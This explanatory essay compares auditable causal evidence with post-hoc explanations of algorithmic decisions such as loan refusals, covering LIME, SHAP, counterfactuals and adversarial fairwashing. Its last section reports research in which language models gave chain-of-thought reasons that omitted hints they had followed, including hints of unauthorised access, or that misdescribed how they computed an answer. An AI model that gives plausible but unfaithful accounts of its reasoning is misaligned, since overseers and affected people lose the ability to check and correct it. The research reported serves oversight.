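# Auditability and Explainability of Algorithmic Decisions: Verifiable Causal Evidence Compared with After-the-Fact Explanation

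## What is the difference between explaining a decision and being able to audit it?

Algorithmic decision-making uses automated processes to decide something about a person, or to produce a score that an official relies on. Lenders, employers, welfare offices and immigration authorities all use it. An organisation explains such a decision by giving reasons for it. It makes the decision auditable by keeping evidence that lets an outsider check how the decision was made. People often call both "transparency", but an organisation can do either one well and the other badly.

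A woman applies for a loan. The lender's software scores each application between 0 and 1, and the lender refuses anyone who scores below 0.45. She scores 0.30. A week later, the lender sends her a letter attributing the refusal to a short credit history and high debts relative to her income. In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) starts from a very similar case and asks what the applicant could do with such a letter. She may think she understands the refusal, but she cannot tell whether the lender had her debts right, whether smaller debts would have got her the loan, or whether people with similar files got loans. To find out, she would need the data the lender held on her, the version of the software that scored it, and a way to run that version again on an altered file. She might not understand this material herself, but an expert acting for her could use it to check the decision without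 relying on the lender's word.

Financial auditors have long ranked evidence along these lines. Azarang (2026) notes in *From Traceability to Justifiability* that auditing standards treat inquiry (asking the people responsible) as weak evidence that an auditor should combine with inspecting records or redoing the work. The letter is this weak kind of evidence because it answers an inquiry.

### Why the lender cannot read the answer off the code

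Here, a model is a function that takes a list of facts about an applicant and returns a number. If x is her file and f is the model, then f(x) = 0.30, and the lender approves when f(x) ≥ 0.45. Someone at the lender chose that threshold, which is not part of the model, so an explanation of the model alone leaves the choice out.

Nobody writes f by hand. Kirat, Tambou and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems*, describe the usual procedure, supervised learning. Developers collect n past cases, each pairing a borrower's file xᵢ with what happened, yᵢ (the borrower repaid or defaulted). They pick a family of candidate functions and a loss l, a number for how far a prediction falls from the true outcome. A program then searches the family for the function with the smallest average loss:

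(1/n) · Σ l(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

People make choices about the data, the model family and the loss function, and they can record those choices. Training then produces numerical parameters that no one chose individually. *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (Beaudouin, Bloch et al., 2020) describes these parameters in neural networks as "virtually incomprehensible for humans". An engineer with full access can inspect every multiplication and still be unable to say how the applicant's short credit history affected the score.

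In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) call this mismatch between machine computation and human reasoning intrinsic opacity. They distinguish it from intentional opacity, which is commercial secrecy, and unwitting opacity, where staff never thought to record how they built or used the system. Better disclosure and record-keeping can do a lot to reduce the last two, but they do not make the parameters legible.

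Published code also tends to be incomplete. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) examined the roughly 615,000 lines of code that the social network X had released from the system that picks posts for its users. The audit started at the finished timeline and traced each component back to its inputs. In thirteen places, the trail ended at something the live system depends on but the release lacks, such as a model, a list of labels or a configuration value. For example, the released code scales down posts from accounts the viewer does not follow by a factor of 0.75, but the live settings can override that number, so a reader cannot tell how much the live system scales them down. Outsiders also cannot confirm that the code a company discloses is the code it runs.

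Kroll (2018), in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, objects to describing software as a black box. Someone judged the software fit for lending, for reasons others can examine, and anyone with access can study its inputs, outputs and effects. On this view, a lender who says the algorithm can't be understood is admitting to bad practice. That seems right about the decision to deploy the system, but it helps less in explaining why this applicant got 0.30, a kind of question Kroll gives much less weight.

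### Faithful and plausible explanations

*Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017) defines an explanation as a description, in terms a person can follow, of how a decision-maker got from particular inputs to a particular conclusion. A useful explanation answers at least one of three questions: what the main factors were, whether changing a certain factor would have changed the decision, and why two similar cases came out differently. The lender's letter answers only the first question.

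An explanation is post-hoc when a person or program produces it after the decision and separately from the computation that made the decision. The letter is one example. Another is a feature attribution, which gives each input a number for its contribution to one output. A third is a paragraph that a language model writes to defend a score it has already given. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) argues that a person who disputes an attribution is therefore disputing an approximation of the model, built by another system with a different logic. At worst, a post-hoc explanation is a rationalisation, a plausible reason that had nothing to do with the result. People also rationalise, and Doshi-Velez and colleagues cite psychological research from the 1970s on how inaccurately people explain their own decisions.

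Researchers therefore distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it describes what produced the output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, and give the example of a judge who relies on one when weighing a prediction that a defendant will reoffend. Reading an explanation more carefully does not reveal whether it is faithful, because people who understood the model well enough to tell would not need the explanation.

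Testing whether an explanation improves people's work also can't show whether it describes the model accurately. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a tool that highlights words in a text to explain a model's answer. It highlights random meaningful words when the answer is right and random punctuation when the answer is wrong. Users would get better at spotting errors, since sensible-looking highlights go with correct answers, but every highlight would still be false as a description of the model. Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any explanation is perfectly faithful, because simplifying leaves something out. They want researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness and find out where a method is faithful enough to use.

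Checking whether the stated reasons are true of the person is easier, but it establishes less. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), a study of language models that screen job applicants, compares the models' assessments with the résumés and states that a match between the two does not show how the model computed its answer. The loan letter could pass this kind of check because her credit history really is short, even though that may have had no effect on the 0.30.

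### Traceability, auditability and accountability

Traceability is the ability to link an outcome to the data, model version, settings and people that produced it. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, imagine a bank whose chatbot steers a customer towards a mortgage that the bank's own underwriters later find unsuitable. To investigate, the bank has to know which version of the chatbot the customer used, which settings were active that day, who approved them, and whether anyone had pushed through an emergency fix. In many organisations, those facts are scattered across configuration files and email threads. *Outlining Traceability* (2021) extends the idea to how and why people created the system.

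A system is auditable if it, its records and the processes around it allow someone independent to check it against a standard. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, add that a system can be auditable without being transparent or explainable, though both help. The loan letter does not provide for such a check, because the lender wrote it and it contains no standard that the decision could fail to meet.

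An audit can begin without an explanation of how a system reaches its decisions. COMPAS is a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, and its maker keeps the formula secret. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica compared its scores with what defendants later did. Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had labelled Black defendants high-risk about twice as often as white defendants. The company disputed that the tool was biased. The journalists found this pattern across thousands of people without knowing the formula, but an individual defendant still could not check his own score.

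Cobbe and colleagues prefer the term "reviewability", which they take from English administrative law. Courts applying that law mostly ask whether a public body decided properly, for example whether it considered the relevant facts and ignored irrelevant ones. They seldom ask whether the outcome was right, and the body has no general duty to give reasons. Applying this approach to software means keeping suitable records from when an organisation commissions a system through its use and any later investigation. A reviewer who doesn't know how the model works inside could then still object that the lender had given it irrelevant facts. Verma and colleagues count reviewability as part of auditability.

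Accountability requires more than this, because it is a relation between people or institutions. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens (2007) defines it as a relation in which an actor, here the lender, must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a regulator or a court. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A lender that published all its records would be transparent, but it would not be accountable in Bovens's sense unless a particular forum examined them. Part of the forum's work is "establishing facts and assigning causality and responsibility", a phrase from the scholar Olsen quoted in *An Interactionist View of Accountability*.

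### What makes an account causal

An account is causal when it implies how changing one thing would change another. An intervention is a deliberate change to one input or one internal part of a system, with the rest held fixed, to see what happens. A counterfactual is a statement of what the output would have been if something had been different.

"Your debts were too high" is hard to refute. A counterfactual version would claim that the applicant would have scored at least 0.45 with half the debts and an otherwise identical file. This version has value as evidence because her expert can test it by running the same version of the model on the altered file. If the model returns 0.47, the claim holds. If it returns 0.38, her debts lowered the score, but halving them would not have got her the loan. If it returns 0.30 again, halving the debts made no difference, and the lender should explain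 why it cited them.

Lenders rarely bind themselves this way. *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (2026) notes that the standard attribution methods do not commit an institution to any causal claim, and it credits Veale and Binns with distinguishing explanation as commitment from explanation as narrative. A lender that lists the influential factors can later say it never promised that changing them would change the outcome.

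### Four questions about one refusal

Most disputes about an automated decision come down to one or more of these:

1. Which system ran, and on which data?
2. Which inputs made a difference to the result?
3. Which internal process produced the result?
4. Were the rule and the result justified?

Suppose the lender proves that it ran a particular version of the model on the applicant's file on 3 March and got 0.30. The applicant still does not know what counted against her or whether the file was accurate. If a clerk had typed an extra zero into her debts, the lender could still prove that it ran the model on that file.

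Knowing the reasons for a decision does not establish which system made it. Han (2026), in *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, reports an experiment on credit data in which a routine model update moved one applicant's score by 0.0092, just enough to cross the lender's threshold. An auditor who has only the updated model cannot reproduce the earlier refusal, and any explanation drawn from that model describes a different decision. Han points out that a bank may have a faithful explanation of a refusal but lack the records to reconstruct the decision, or may rerun the whole process perfectly without learning why it produced that result.

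If her expert tests the right version and finds that the debts did make a difference, the expert still won't know how. One model might subtract a penalty for debt. Another might match her with past borrowers who had a similar mix of debt, rent and credit history, and mark down the whole group. The two could give the same results on every altered file the expert tried. Jacovi and Goldberg found that much work on faithfulness assumes that models which make the same predictions reason in the same way, an assumption they state but do not defend. The applicant may not care which mechanism it was, but a regulator would, because the two models could give different results on untested files.

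A complete account of the mechanism would not settle whether the lender ought to decide this way. Kroll imagines a credit model that has learned to score borrowers by the quality of their clothes, which may well track income. An intervention that changed the clothing entry would change the score, confirming that clothes cause it. But nice clothes do not make anyone creditworthy, and Kroll would have the lender reject the model. Rejecting it requires a standard from outside the model, whether from law, the lender's own policy or sound statistics. A foolish rule can also give the right result, for example by refusing an applicant who could not have repaid. Azarang draws a similar distinction for the release of AI systems. Records of where something came from and how it relates to other things only describe it, while a check on whether the evidence at the time justified the step can find that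 it did not.

### Where explanation and audit overlap

An auditor can test an explanation. *Large Language Models as Explainable Cyberattack Detectors for Energy Industrial Control Systems* (2026) describes a classifier that labels network traffic and a second program that lists the snippets of data supporting each label. The study then runs the classifier on those snippets alone, to see whether they are enough to produce the same label, and on everything except the snippets, to see whether the label depended on them. These tests tend to expose explanations that cite evidence the classifier didn't need. This weakens the objection that post-hoc explanations are only approximations, because an outside auditor with access to the model can check how good the approximation is in a given case.

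A decision can also pass every check and remain unintelligible to the person it concerns. The lender might show an examiner the right version, the right data, a successful rerun and a sound policy behind the threshold. The applicant would then have good reason to believe that the lender had followed a defensible rule, but she would not know what to change before applying again. Cobbe and colleagues doubt that the burden of understanding and challenging models should fall on people like her, which is a reason to have competent reviewers but hardly justifies sending her no letter. Beaudouin and colleagues give the example of a semi-autonomous car that does not slow down for a cyclist. Crash investigators need a detailed record of everything the car's systems computed, while the driver needed to know, in time to brake, that the car had not detected the cyclist.

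## How do post-hoc explanation methods work, and how can they mislead?

A lender that cannot interpret its own model can run a second program on it to find reasons to put in a refusal letter. This program feeds the model altered versions of the applicant's file and uses the resulting scores to produce a short explanation of the refusal. The best-known methods of this kind are LIME and SHAP, which produce feature attributions, and counterfactual explanations, which describe a change that would have reversed the decision. All of them try to identify which inputs made a difference. They do not trace the model's internal process, and they cannot show whether the lender's rule was fair.

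### LIME fits a simple model around one case

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. It relies on the fact that a small enough piece of a curve looks nearly straight. LIME fits a linear model, which simply adds up weighted features, to the complex model's behaviour close to one case. The weights then serve as the explanation. For the loan applicant, the procedure would go roughly like this:

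1. Describe her file as a list of components that a person can recognise and that are either present or absent, such as "large debts" and "short credit history".
2. Make thousands of copies of the file, each with a random selection of components removed.
3. Run the lender's model on every copy and record the scores.
4. Give each copy a weight that shrinks as the copy becomes less like the original.
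5. Find the linear model, using at most K components, that best reproduces the recorded scores, with errors on the heavily weighted copies counting most.

If f is the lender's model and g is a candidate linear model, LIME looks for the g that minimises

Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

Here z is an altered copy of her file, z′ is the same copy written as a list of present and absent components, and πₓ(z) is the copy's weight. Ribeiro and colleagues set the weight to exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is the distance between the copy and the original and σ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance.

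To test whether the weights were faithful, Ribeiro and colleagues ran LIME on simple classifiers that used at most ten features for any case, so they knew which features mattered. LIME recovered more than 90% of these features. In another experiment, they deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. Of 27 graduate students shown its predictions, 10 trusted it and 12 suspected it was using the snow. After the students saw LIME's explanations, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned the snow.

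LIME has limits that its inventors acknowledge. If the model curves sharply even close to the applicant's file, no straight line will describe it. The list of components may also omit the one that matters. For example, a classifier that labels sepia photographs "retro" responds to a tint that covers the whole image, so LIME cannot explain it by removing patches. Different choices of σ, K and the measure of distance can also produce different explanations of the same refusal. Chance affects the explanation too, because LIME draws the copies at random. Ribeiro and colleagues considered the method fairly robust to this randomness, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identified the sampling as a source of uncertainty that users should not overlook.

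### SHAP divides the score among the features

Lundberg and Lee (2017) proposed SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. SHAP uses a formula from game theory that Lloyd Shapley developed in the early 1950s to divide a team's winnings among its players according to what each contributed. In SHAP, the players are the features, and the winnings are the gap between the applicant's score and the average score.

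Let F be the set of all features, and let v(S) be the score one would expect knowing only the features in some subset S. The contribution of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every subset S that leaves out i. The second bracket is the change in the expected score on learning feature i when one already knows S. The first bracket is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. The formula therefore averages the effect of learning feature i over every order in which one could learn the features.

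Suppose the lender's model uses only income and debt. Knowing nothing about the applicant, one would expect the average score of 0.50. Her income alone would raise the expectation to 0.60, and her debt alone would lower it to 0.30. With both, one gets her actual score, 0.30. Two features allow two orderings:

| Order of learning | Change from income | Change from debt |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then debt | 0.60 − 0.50 = +0.10 | 0.30 − 0.60 = −0.30 |
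| Debt, then income | 0.30 − 0.30 = 0 | 0.30 − 0.50 = −0.20 |
| Average (the SHAP value) | +0.05 | −0.25 |

The contributions add up to −0.20, the gap between 0.50 and 0.30. The lender could report that her debt counted heavily against her and her income slightly in her favour.

A higher income might not have helped the applicant, even though income's attribution is +0.05. In the second row, income adds nothing once her debt is known. If that is because the model gives 0.30 to everyone with debts as large as hers, whatever they earn, then no change to her income could have moved her score. The +0.05 comes entirely from the ordering in which income comes first. The −0.25 for debt also does not show what smaller debts would have done, because it is an average of two differences, neither of which describes a particular reduction she could make. An attribution divides up the score she received,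 and does not show whether a different income or debt would have changed it.

Lundberg and Lee justify SHAP with a uniqueness theorem. They showed that, among methods that explain a score by adding up contributions, only Shapley values meet three conditions: the contributions add up to the score, a feature missing from the input gets zero, and a feature's contribution never falls when the model changes so that the feature matters at least as much in every combination. LIME is also additive, but it usually doesn't meet all three conditions because its users choose its weights by rule of thumb. With one choice of weights, LIME's regression yields Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee use this as a shortcut because an exact calculation for 20 features would involve more than a million subsets.

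However, the theorem takes v as given, and there are several reasonable ways to define it. To find the expected score for someone with the applicant's income, the lender has to choose which debt values to average over. It could use the debts of the whole population, a simplification Lundberg and Lee describe for independent features, or only the debts of people with the same income. Suppose people with her income tend to borrow heavily, and the second approach gives 0.44 instead of 0.60. The same calculation then gives −0.03 for income and −0.17 for debt. Her income now counts against her, although neither the model nor her file has changed. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a recent taxonomy of these methods, still describes the choice of v as open and consequential.

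### Counterfactual explanations look for the nearest approval

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed telling people what would have changed a decision. In their example, a lender refuses a loan to someone with an income of £30,000 and explains that an income of £45,000 would have been enough. The researchers wanted explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it or get a better one next time, and they argued that none of this requires explaining the model's internal logic.

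To produce such a statement, a program searches for an altered file x′ that gets the desired score and is as close as possible to the real file x. Wachter and colleagues suggest measuring closeness by

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

where the sum runs over the features k, and MADₖ (the median absolute deviation) measures how much feature k typically varies between people. Dividing by it makes a change small if people commonly differ by that much. Adding up absolute differences also favours answers that change only a few features, which are easier to read.

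The choice of distance can greatly change the counterfactual. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and law school entrance exam score. For one student with a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3, the network predicted a below-average result, and the researchers searched for the nearest file with an average prediction. With ordinary squared distance, that file had a grade average of 8.4, far outside the normal range. With the distance described above, it had an exam score of 34.9 and the same grade average. For two Black students, the counterfactual changed their race to white and raised their exam scores, showing that the network's predictions depended on race.

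A counterfactual explanation, unlike an attribution, makes a claim that the applicant's expert can test on the model. But the lender can still choose which true counterfactual to give. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, generated more than 100 counterfactuals for each individual in a standard dataset of German credit applicants. The lender could truthfully tell the applicant that five more years of credit history would have been enough, and leave out that paying off one credit card would also have been enough. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several different counterfactuals, partly because the nearest one may involve something the person cannot change.

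Following the advice about one of the model's inputs may also change others. If the applicant changes jobs to earn more, she may lose the years of steady employment that the model also rewards. Wachter and colleagues accept that their method treats the features as independent. They defend this partly because people can use counterfactuals to look for mistakes in their data, and a typing error in one entry doesn't change the others. This is a good defence for someone checking her file, but it doesn't help someone planning her next application. The advice may also fail if the lender changes its model. Bordt and colleagues found that fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one type of model on the German data still worked for another type that had reached the same decision.

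### The methods often disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used attribution methods at work. Almost all routinely ran more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. One had seen a past bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another.

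Krishna and colleagues then measured the conflicts among LIME, a version of SHAP and four methods that use gradients, which measure how steeply the score changes as each input changes slightly. Their simplest measure was the share of the top k features that two explanations had in common. Stricter measures also required the features to have the same rank or the same sign. On the COMPAS data about criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in opposing orders for some defendants. The conflicts were generally worse on the German credit data, which has 20 features compared with seven in COMPAS. For a classifier of news articles, most pairs gave fewer than 10% of the top words the same rank.

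On photographs, LIME and SHAP ranked patches of the image very similarly, with a correlation of about 0.90, but two of the gradient methods, which ranked individual pixels, were almost uncorrelated (0.001). When Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on, in 86% of responses the practitioners either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to choose.

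Two conflicting explanations can both be correctly calculated. A gradient measures the effect of a tiny change to the applicant's debts, while a SHAP value compares her with a reference population. Bordt and colleagues argue that this supports their case, because each method measures something different and no fact about the model makes one of them the right explanation. An applicant whose letter gives debt as "the main factor" cannot tell from it which method the lender used, and another method might have put income first.

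### Some explanations barely depend on the model

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested methods that highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a classifier. They replaced a trained network's learned parameters with random numbers, layer by layer, until nothing it had learned was left. If the highlighting explains what the network learned, it should change drastically during this process. It hardly changed for two methods, Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM, but it did change for plain gradients and GradCAM.

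Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on images with shuffled labels, so the networks had no real connection between image and label to learn. Guided BackProp still highlighted plausible parts of the images. Its output looked much like that of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines and uses no trained model. People may have found these highlights convincing because outlines tend to coincide with the objects they would point to themselves.

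The evidence that explanations can mislead is stronger than the evidence against particular methods. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of the randomisation test depend on the images and the task. Guided BackProp passed when the test used composite images of two objects, only one of which determined the label, and it highlighted the right object. But explanations of models trained on tables of personal data can fail in the same way. Bordt and colleagues trained one classifier on real breast cancer data, where it was 96% accurate, and the same kind of classifier on randomly assigned labels. The SHAP explanations of the two were hard to tell apart.

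### What the impossibility theorem proves

These experiments don't rule out that a better attribution method would solve the problem, but *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a large class of methods, those that are both complete and linear, cannot. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the person's score and the average score over some reference population. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate terms for each feature, each feature gets the attribution that its own term would get alone. Both SHAP and Integrated Gradients have these properties. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a baseline input, such as a black image, to the real one.

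A model with one feature shows the cause of the problem. Suppose the lender's score depends only on debt, the average score is 0.50 and the applicant gets 0.30. Completeness then requires debt's attribution to be 0.30 − 0.50 = −0.20. That number depends only on her score and the average, not on how her score would change if her debt changed slightly. A slightly smaller debt could raise her score in one model and lower it in another, but debt gets −0.20 in both as long as both models give her 0.30 and have an average of 0.50.

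Bilodeau and colleagues give a general method for building such pairs. They choose any behaviour close to the applicant's file, then change the function elsewhere until the average produces the attribution they want. Linearity lets them do this for one feature of a model with many.

The theorem concerns anyone who uses attributions to choose between two hypotheses about a model, for example that raising a feature would raise the score or that it would lower it. Call the hypotheses H₀ and H₁. The specificity of the person's rule is its worst-case chance of accepting H₀ when H₀ is true, and its sensitivity is its worst-case chance of accepting H₁ when H₁ is true. For every rule that uses only the output of a complete and linear method,

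specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Someone who ignored the model and tossed a coin would get 0.5 for both, which already meets this limit. In the worst case, then, the attribution does no better than a coin toss.

The proof assumes that the feature varies over a range, that the reference population includes people outside the neighbourhood of interest, and that the family of models includes functions made of joined straight pieces. Ordinary neural networks meet the last condition, but linear models don't, and most attribution methods give correct answers for them. The theorem also doesn't cover LIME or plain gradients, and a plain gradient reliably shows the effect of a sufficiently small change.

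Bilodeau and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence that attributions can also fail outside the worst case. First, they analyse a very simple family of one-feature curves with a randomly chosen coefficient and show that, under the conditions they set, the sign of the attribution is wrong between a quarter and half of the time. Second, they trained neural networks on real datasets, changed one feature at a time and compared the actual effects with the attributions. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing at identifying which direction of change would raise the output and whether the model was sensitive to a feature. LIME and gradients could do better on simple tabular data, but every method was about as good as chance on images. The experiments are more persuasive than the analysis of curves because they used models trained in the normal way.

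### Attempts at repair

Researchers have proposed principled ways to choose LIME's settings and ways to report how uncertain its results are, both of which help with noise. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) made agreement between explanation methods part of a model's training, so that developers can decide how much disagreement to accept. A bank could then avoid sending out an explanation that another method contradicts. But two methods can agree and both be wrong about what would have changed the decision. Training for agreement also produces a different model than training for accuracy alone would.

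The impossibility theorem still limits newer versions of SHAP, including faster or more stable ones, if they are complete and linear and the model is flexible enough. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend giving up the general-purpose attribution score. Someone with a specific question, such as whether smaller debts would have got her the loan, can run the model repeatedly on altered copies of her application and compare the results.

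### When the explainer has something to lose

The failures described so far can happen to an honest lender. Bordt and colleagues consider what happens when the lender doesn't want its decision challenged. They call a situation cooperative when everyone involved wants the system to work well, as when engineers look for faults in their own model. A refused loan is adversarial because the lender writes the explanation and the applicant may use it to contest the decision.

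The lender can influence the explanation without falsifying anything, because it chooses the explanation method, the settings and often the reference population. Bordt and colleagues give a small example in which switching the reference population from the whole population to one group moves almost all of the attribution from one feature to the other. The lender's choice of model can also change the explanation. On a diabetes dataset, they trained a linear model and a random forest (a collection of decision trees) that agreed on 94% of predictions, and found that SHAP explanations of the same prediction could differ depending on which model had made it. Because each of these choices is defensible on its own, an outside examiner would struggle to show that the lender had done anything wrong. Even proof that the lender had computed the explanation correctly would not show whether it had picked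 a convenient method.

Explanations can also be deliberately deceptive. LIME and SHAP learn about a model by running it on artificial files, many of which do not resemble any real person's. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) showed that a system can discriminate against real people but not on the artificial files, so that the explanation points to harmless features. *Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) examined another method. Many simple models can imitate an unfair system reasonably well, and some of them look fairer than the system does. A dishonest company could search for one of those and present it as the explanation. An examiner who can read the code might discover the first kind of deception. The second is harder to detect without access to the original system, because the substitute matches most of its decisions.

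Bordt and colleagues conclude that a lender's explanations are of little use to an examiner. She must be able to run the model to check whether the explanations have any connection with it, and if she can run it, she can test it for discrimination directly on cases she chooses. Some of her tests might closely resemble LIME, but she would have designed them. The argument is convincing when applied to regulators and expert witnesses. Most applicants, however, cannot run the model, and the lender's explanation may be the only one they can get.

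### Are these methods insincere by design?

Babic and Cohen (2023) argue in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"* that explanation algorithms are "insincere-by-design", even when honest lenders use them, because a second model supplies reasons for a decision that the first model made.

A post-hoc explanation algorithm can be compared to a court clerk. A judge refuses a prisoner parole, and the prisoner asks the clerk why. The clerk looks through the morning's cases and notices that everyone who got parole had earned a high school equivalency diploma in prison, while this prisoner had not. The clerk gives that as the reason. It fits the morning's decisions, but the clerk doesn't know whether the judge cared about diplomas, and the prisoner might spend a year earning one and still be refused parole.

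Babic and Cohen also imagine a law school that selects students with a neural network and explains each rejection with a straight-line approximation. Two rejected applicants receive different lines, each of which explains one rejection but would have admitted the other applicant. If the applicants compared explanations, they would find that the school had given at least one of them a rule it did not apply. The lines also mislead people who apply them too far from the cases they fit. An applicant with a very high exam score might conclude from one line that a grade average of 3.0 would get her in, when the network requires about 3.4.

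The comparison with the clerk is a little unfair to LIME. The clerk only looked at decisions the judge had already made, whereas LIME runs the model again on altered cases, which is like asking the judge to decide again as if the prisoner had a diploma. Two applicants can be expected to get different lines, because a curve has different slopes in different places, and each line can describe the network well near one applicant. The line becomes a false reason when the school presents it as the formula that decided her case, and a letter headed "reasons for our decision" encourages that mistake.

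The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield questions how much the actual reason matters. On her view, which Babic and Cohen discuss, an applicant is entitled to a justification that follows the community's rules. If her credit score and income really were too low, the bank may cite either, regardless of how the model used them. Babic and Cohen reply with the case of a man who is told after a date that he is too short, and later sees the woman with someone shorter. Learning that height is a permissible reason for turning someone down would not satisfy him. The stakes are higher in lending, where a bank whose model had responded to an applicant's race could still truthfully cite her low income. A justification that meets Hadfield's standard can show that the bank had a permissible ground for refusing her, but it cannot rule out that the bank refused her on a forbidden one.

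Babic and Cohen, like the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, see more promise in models simple enough to understand without a second model. The philosopher Will Fleisher defends post-hoc explanations. In *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (2022), he compares them to the idealised models that scientists use. The ideal gas law falsely treats molecules as points that take up no space, but it helps people understand why heating a sealed container raises the pressure. An approximation of a complex model could likewise omit or distort a great deal and still give someone a real understanding of how the complex model behaves.

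This seems a sound reply to anyone who rejects an explanation merely because it simplifies. But physicists have tested the gas law against real gases and know roughly where it breaks down. The loan applicant doesn't know this about the lender's approximation. The lender could tell her some of it by reporting how closely the simple model matched the real one for applications like hers, as Ribeiro and colleagues suggested for LIME.

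Developers are in a much better position to use these methods, and they have no motive to mislead themselves. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it was 94% accurate on test messages from the same collection. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", which appeared in the headers of many of the atheist messages and has nothing to do with religion. On new web pages, the classifier was only 57% accurate. Training it without many of the misleading words lowered its accuracy on the original messages to 89% but raised its accuracy on the web pages to 69%. The developers needed LIME only to identify suspect words, because they could then remove them, retrain the classifier and see whether it improved.

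## When a language model gives its reasons, are they the reasons it acted on?

People often explain their choices with reasons that had no influence on what they chose. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to pick the best of four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. When the researchers asked why, nobody mentioned position, and almost everyone denied that it could have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often work out the causes of their own behaviour as an onlooker would, by thinking of a sensible reason for it.

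A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Suppose the lender replaces its scoring software with a language model, which processes the applicant's file, writes a page of reasoning about her debts and recommends a refusal. The model produces that page in the same way as any other text. For each word, a neural network carries out a huge number of calculations on everything written so far, and only the resulting word appears on the page. Developers train models to write text that people rate highly or that ends in a correct answer. Text can meet either aim without describing the calculations behind it, so the page may not be a record of how the model reached its recommendation, even though it looks like one.

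An explanation that a language model writes after its answer cannot have affected that answer. Reasoning text written before the answer, called a chain of thought, can affect it because the model processes that text when producing the answer. Developers now train "reasoning models" to write long chains of thought, which often improve their answers to hard problems. Even so, a chain of thought may have little effect on the answer, or may leave out what did affect it.

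A language model can explain a simple sum by describing a method quite different from the one it used. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recounts an experiment in which Lindsey and colleagues traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Some of the network's internal components worked like a lookup table for rough sums, such as a number near 36 plus a number near 60, and others calculated. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described adding digit by digit and carrying, the method taught in school. A reader would have found nothing wrong with this explanation, because it describes a correct way to add, and an onlooker would have guessed the same method.

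### The hint test

Researchers can rarely trace a whole decision inside a large model. Most tests of a model's stated reasons therefore plant an influence and check whether the reasons mention it. The usual procedure is:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask the question again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a note that a Stanford professor favours it.
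3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option.
4. Check whether the reasoning in those cases acknowledges the hint.

The faithfulness rate is the share of switches in which the reasoning acknowledged the hint. A lender could run a similar test by adding a line to an applicant's file saying that a senior manager favours refusal. If the recommendation changes from approval to refusal and the reasoning discusses only the applicant's debts, the reasoning has left out the added line, which changed the recommendation.

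Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023 with GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, both now very old models. In one experiment, they gave the models example questions in which the correct answer always had the same letter. The models then often chose that letter on new questions where it was wrong, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. According to Barez and colleagues, the models' explanations never mentioned the pattern and instead argued for whichever answer the model had picked.

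Chen and colleagues at Anthropic repeated the test in 2025 on two reasoning models. They reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. For more worrying hints, such as a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so the omissions did not come from a preference for brevity.

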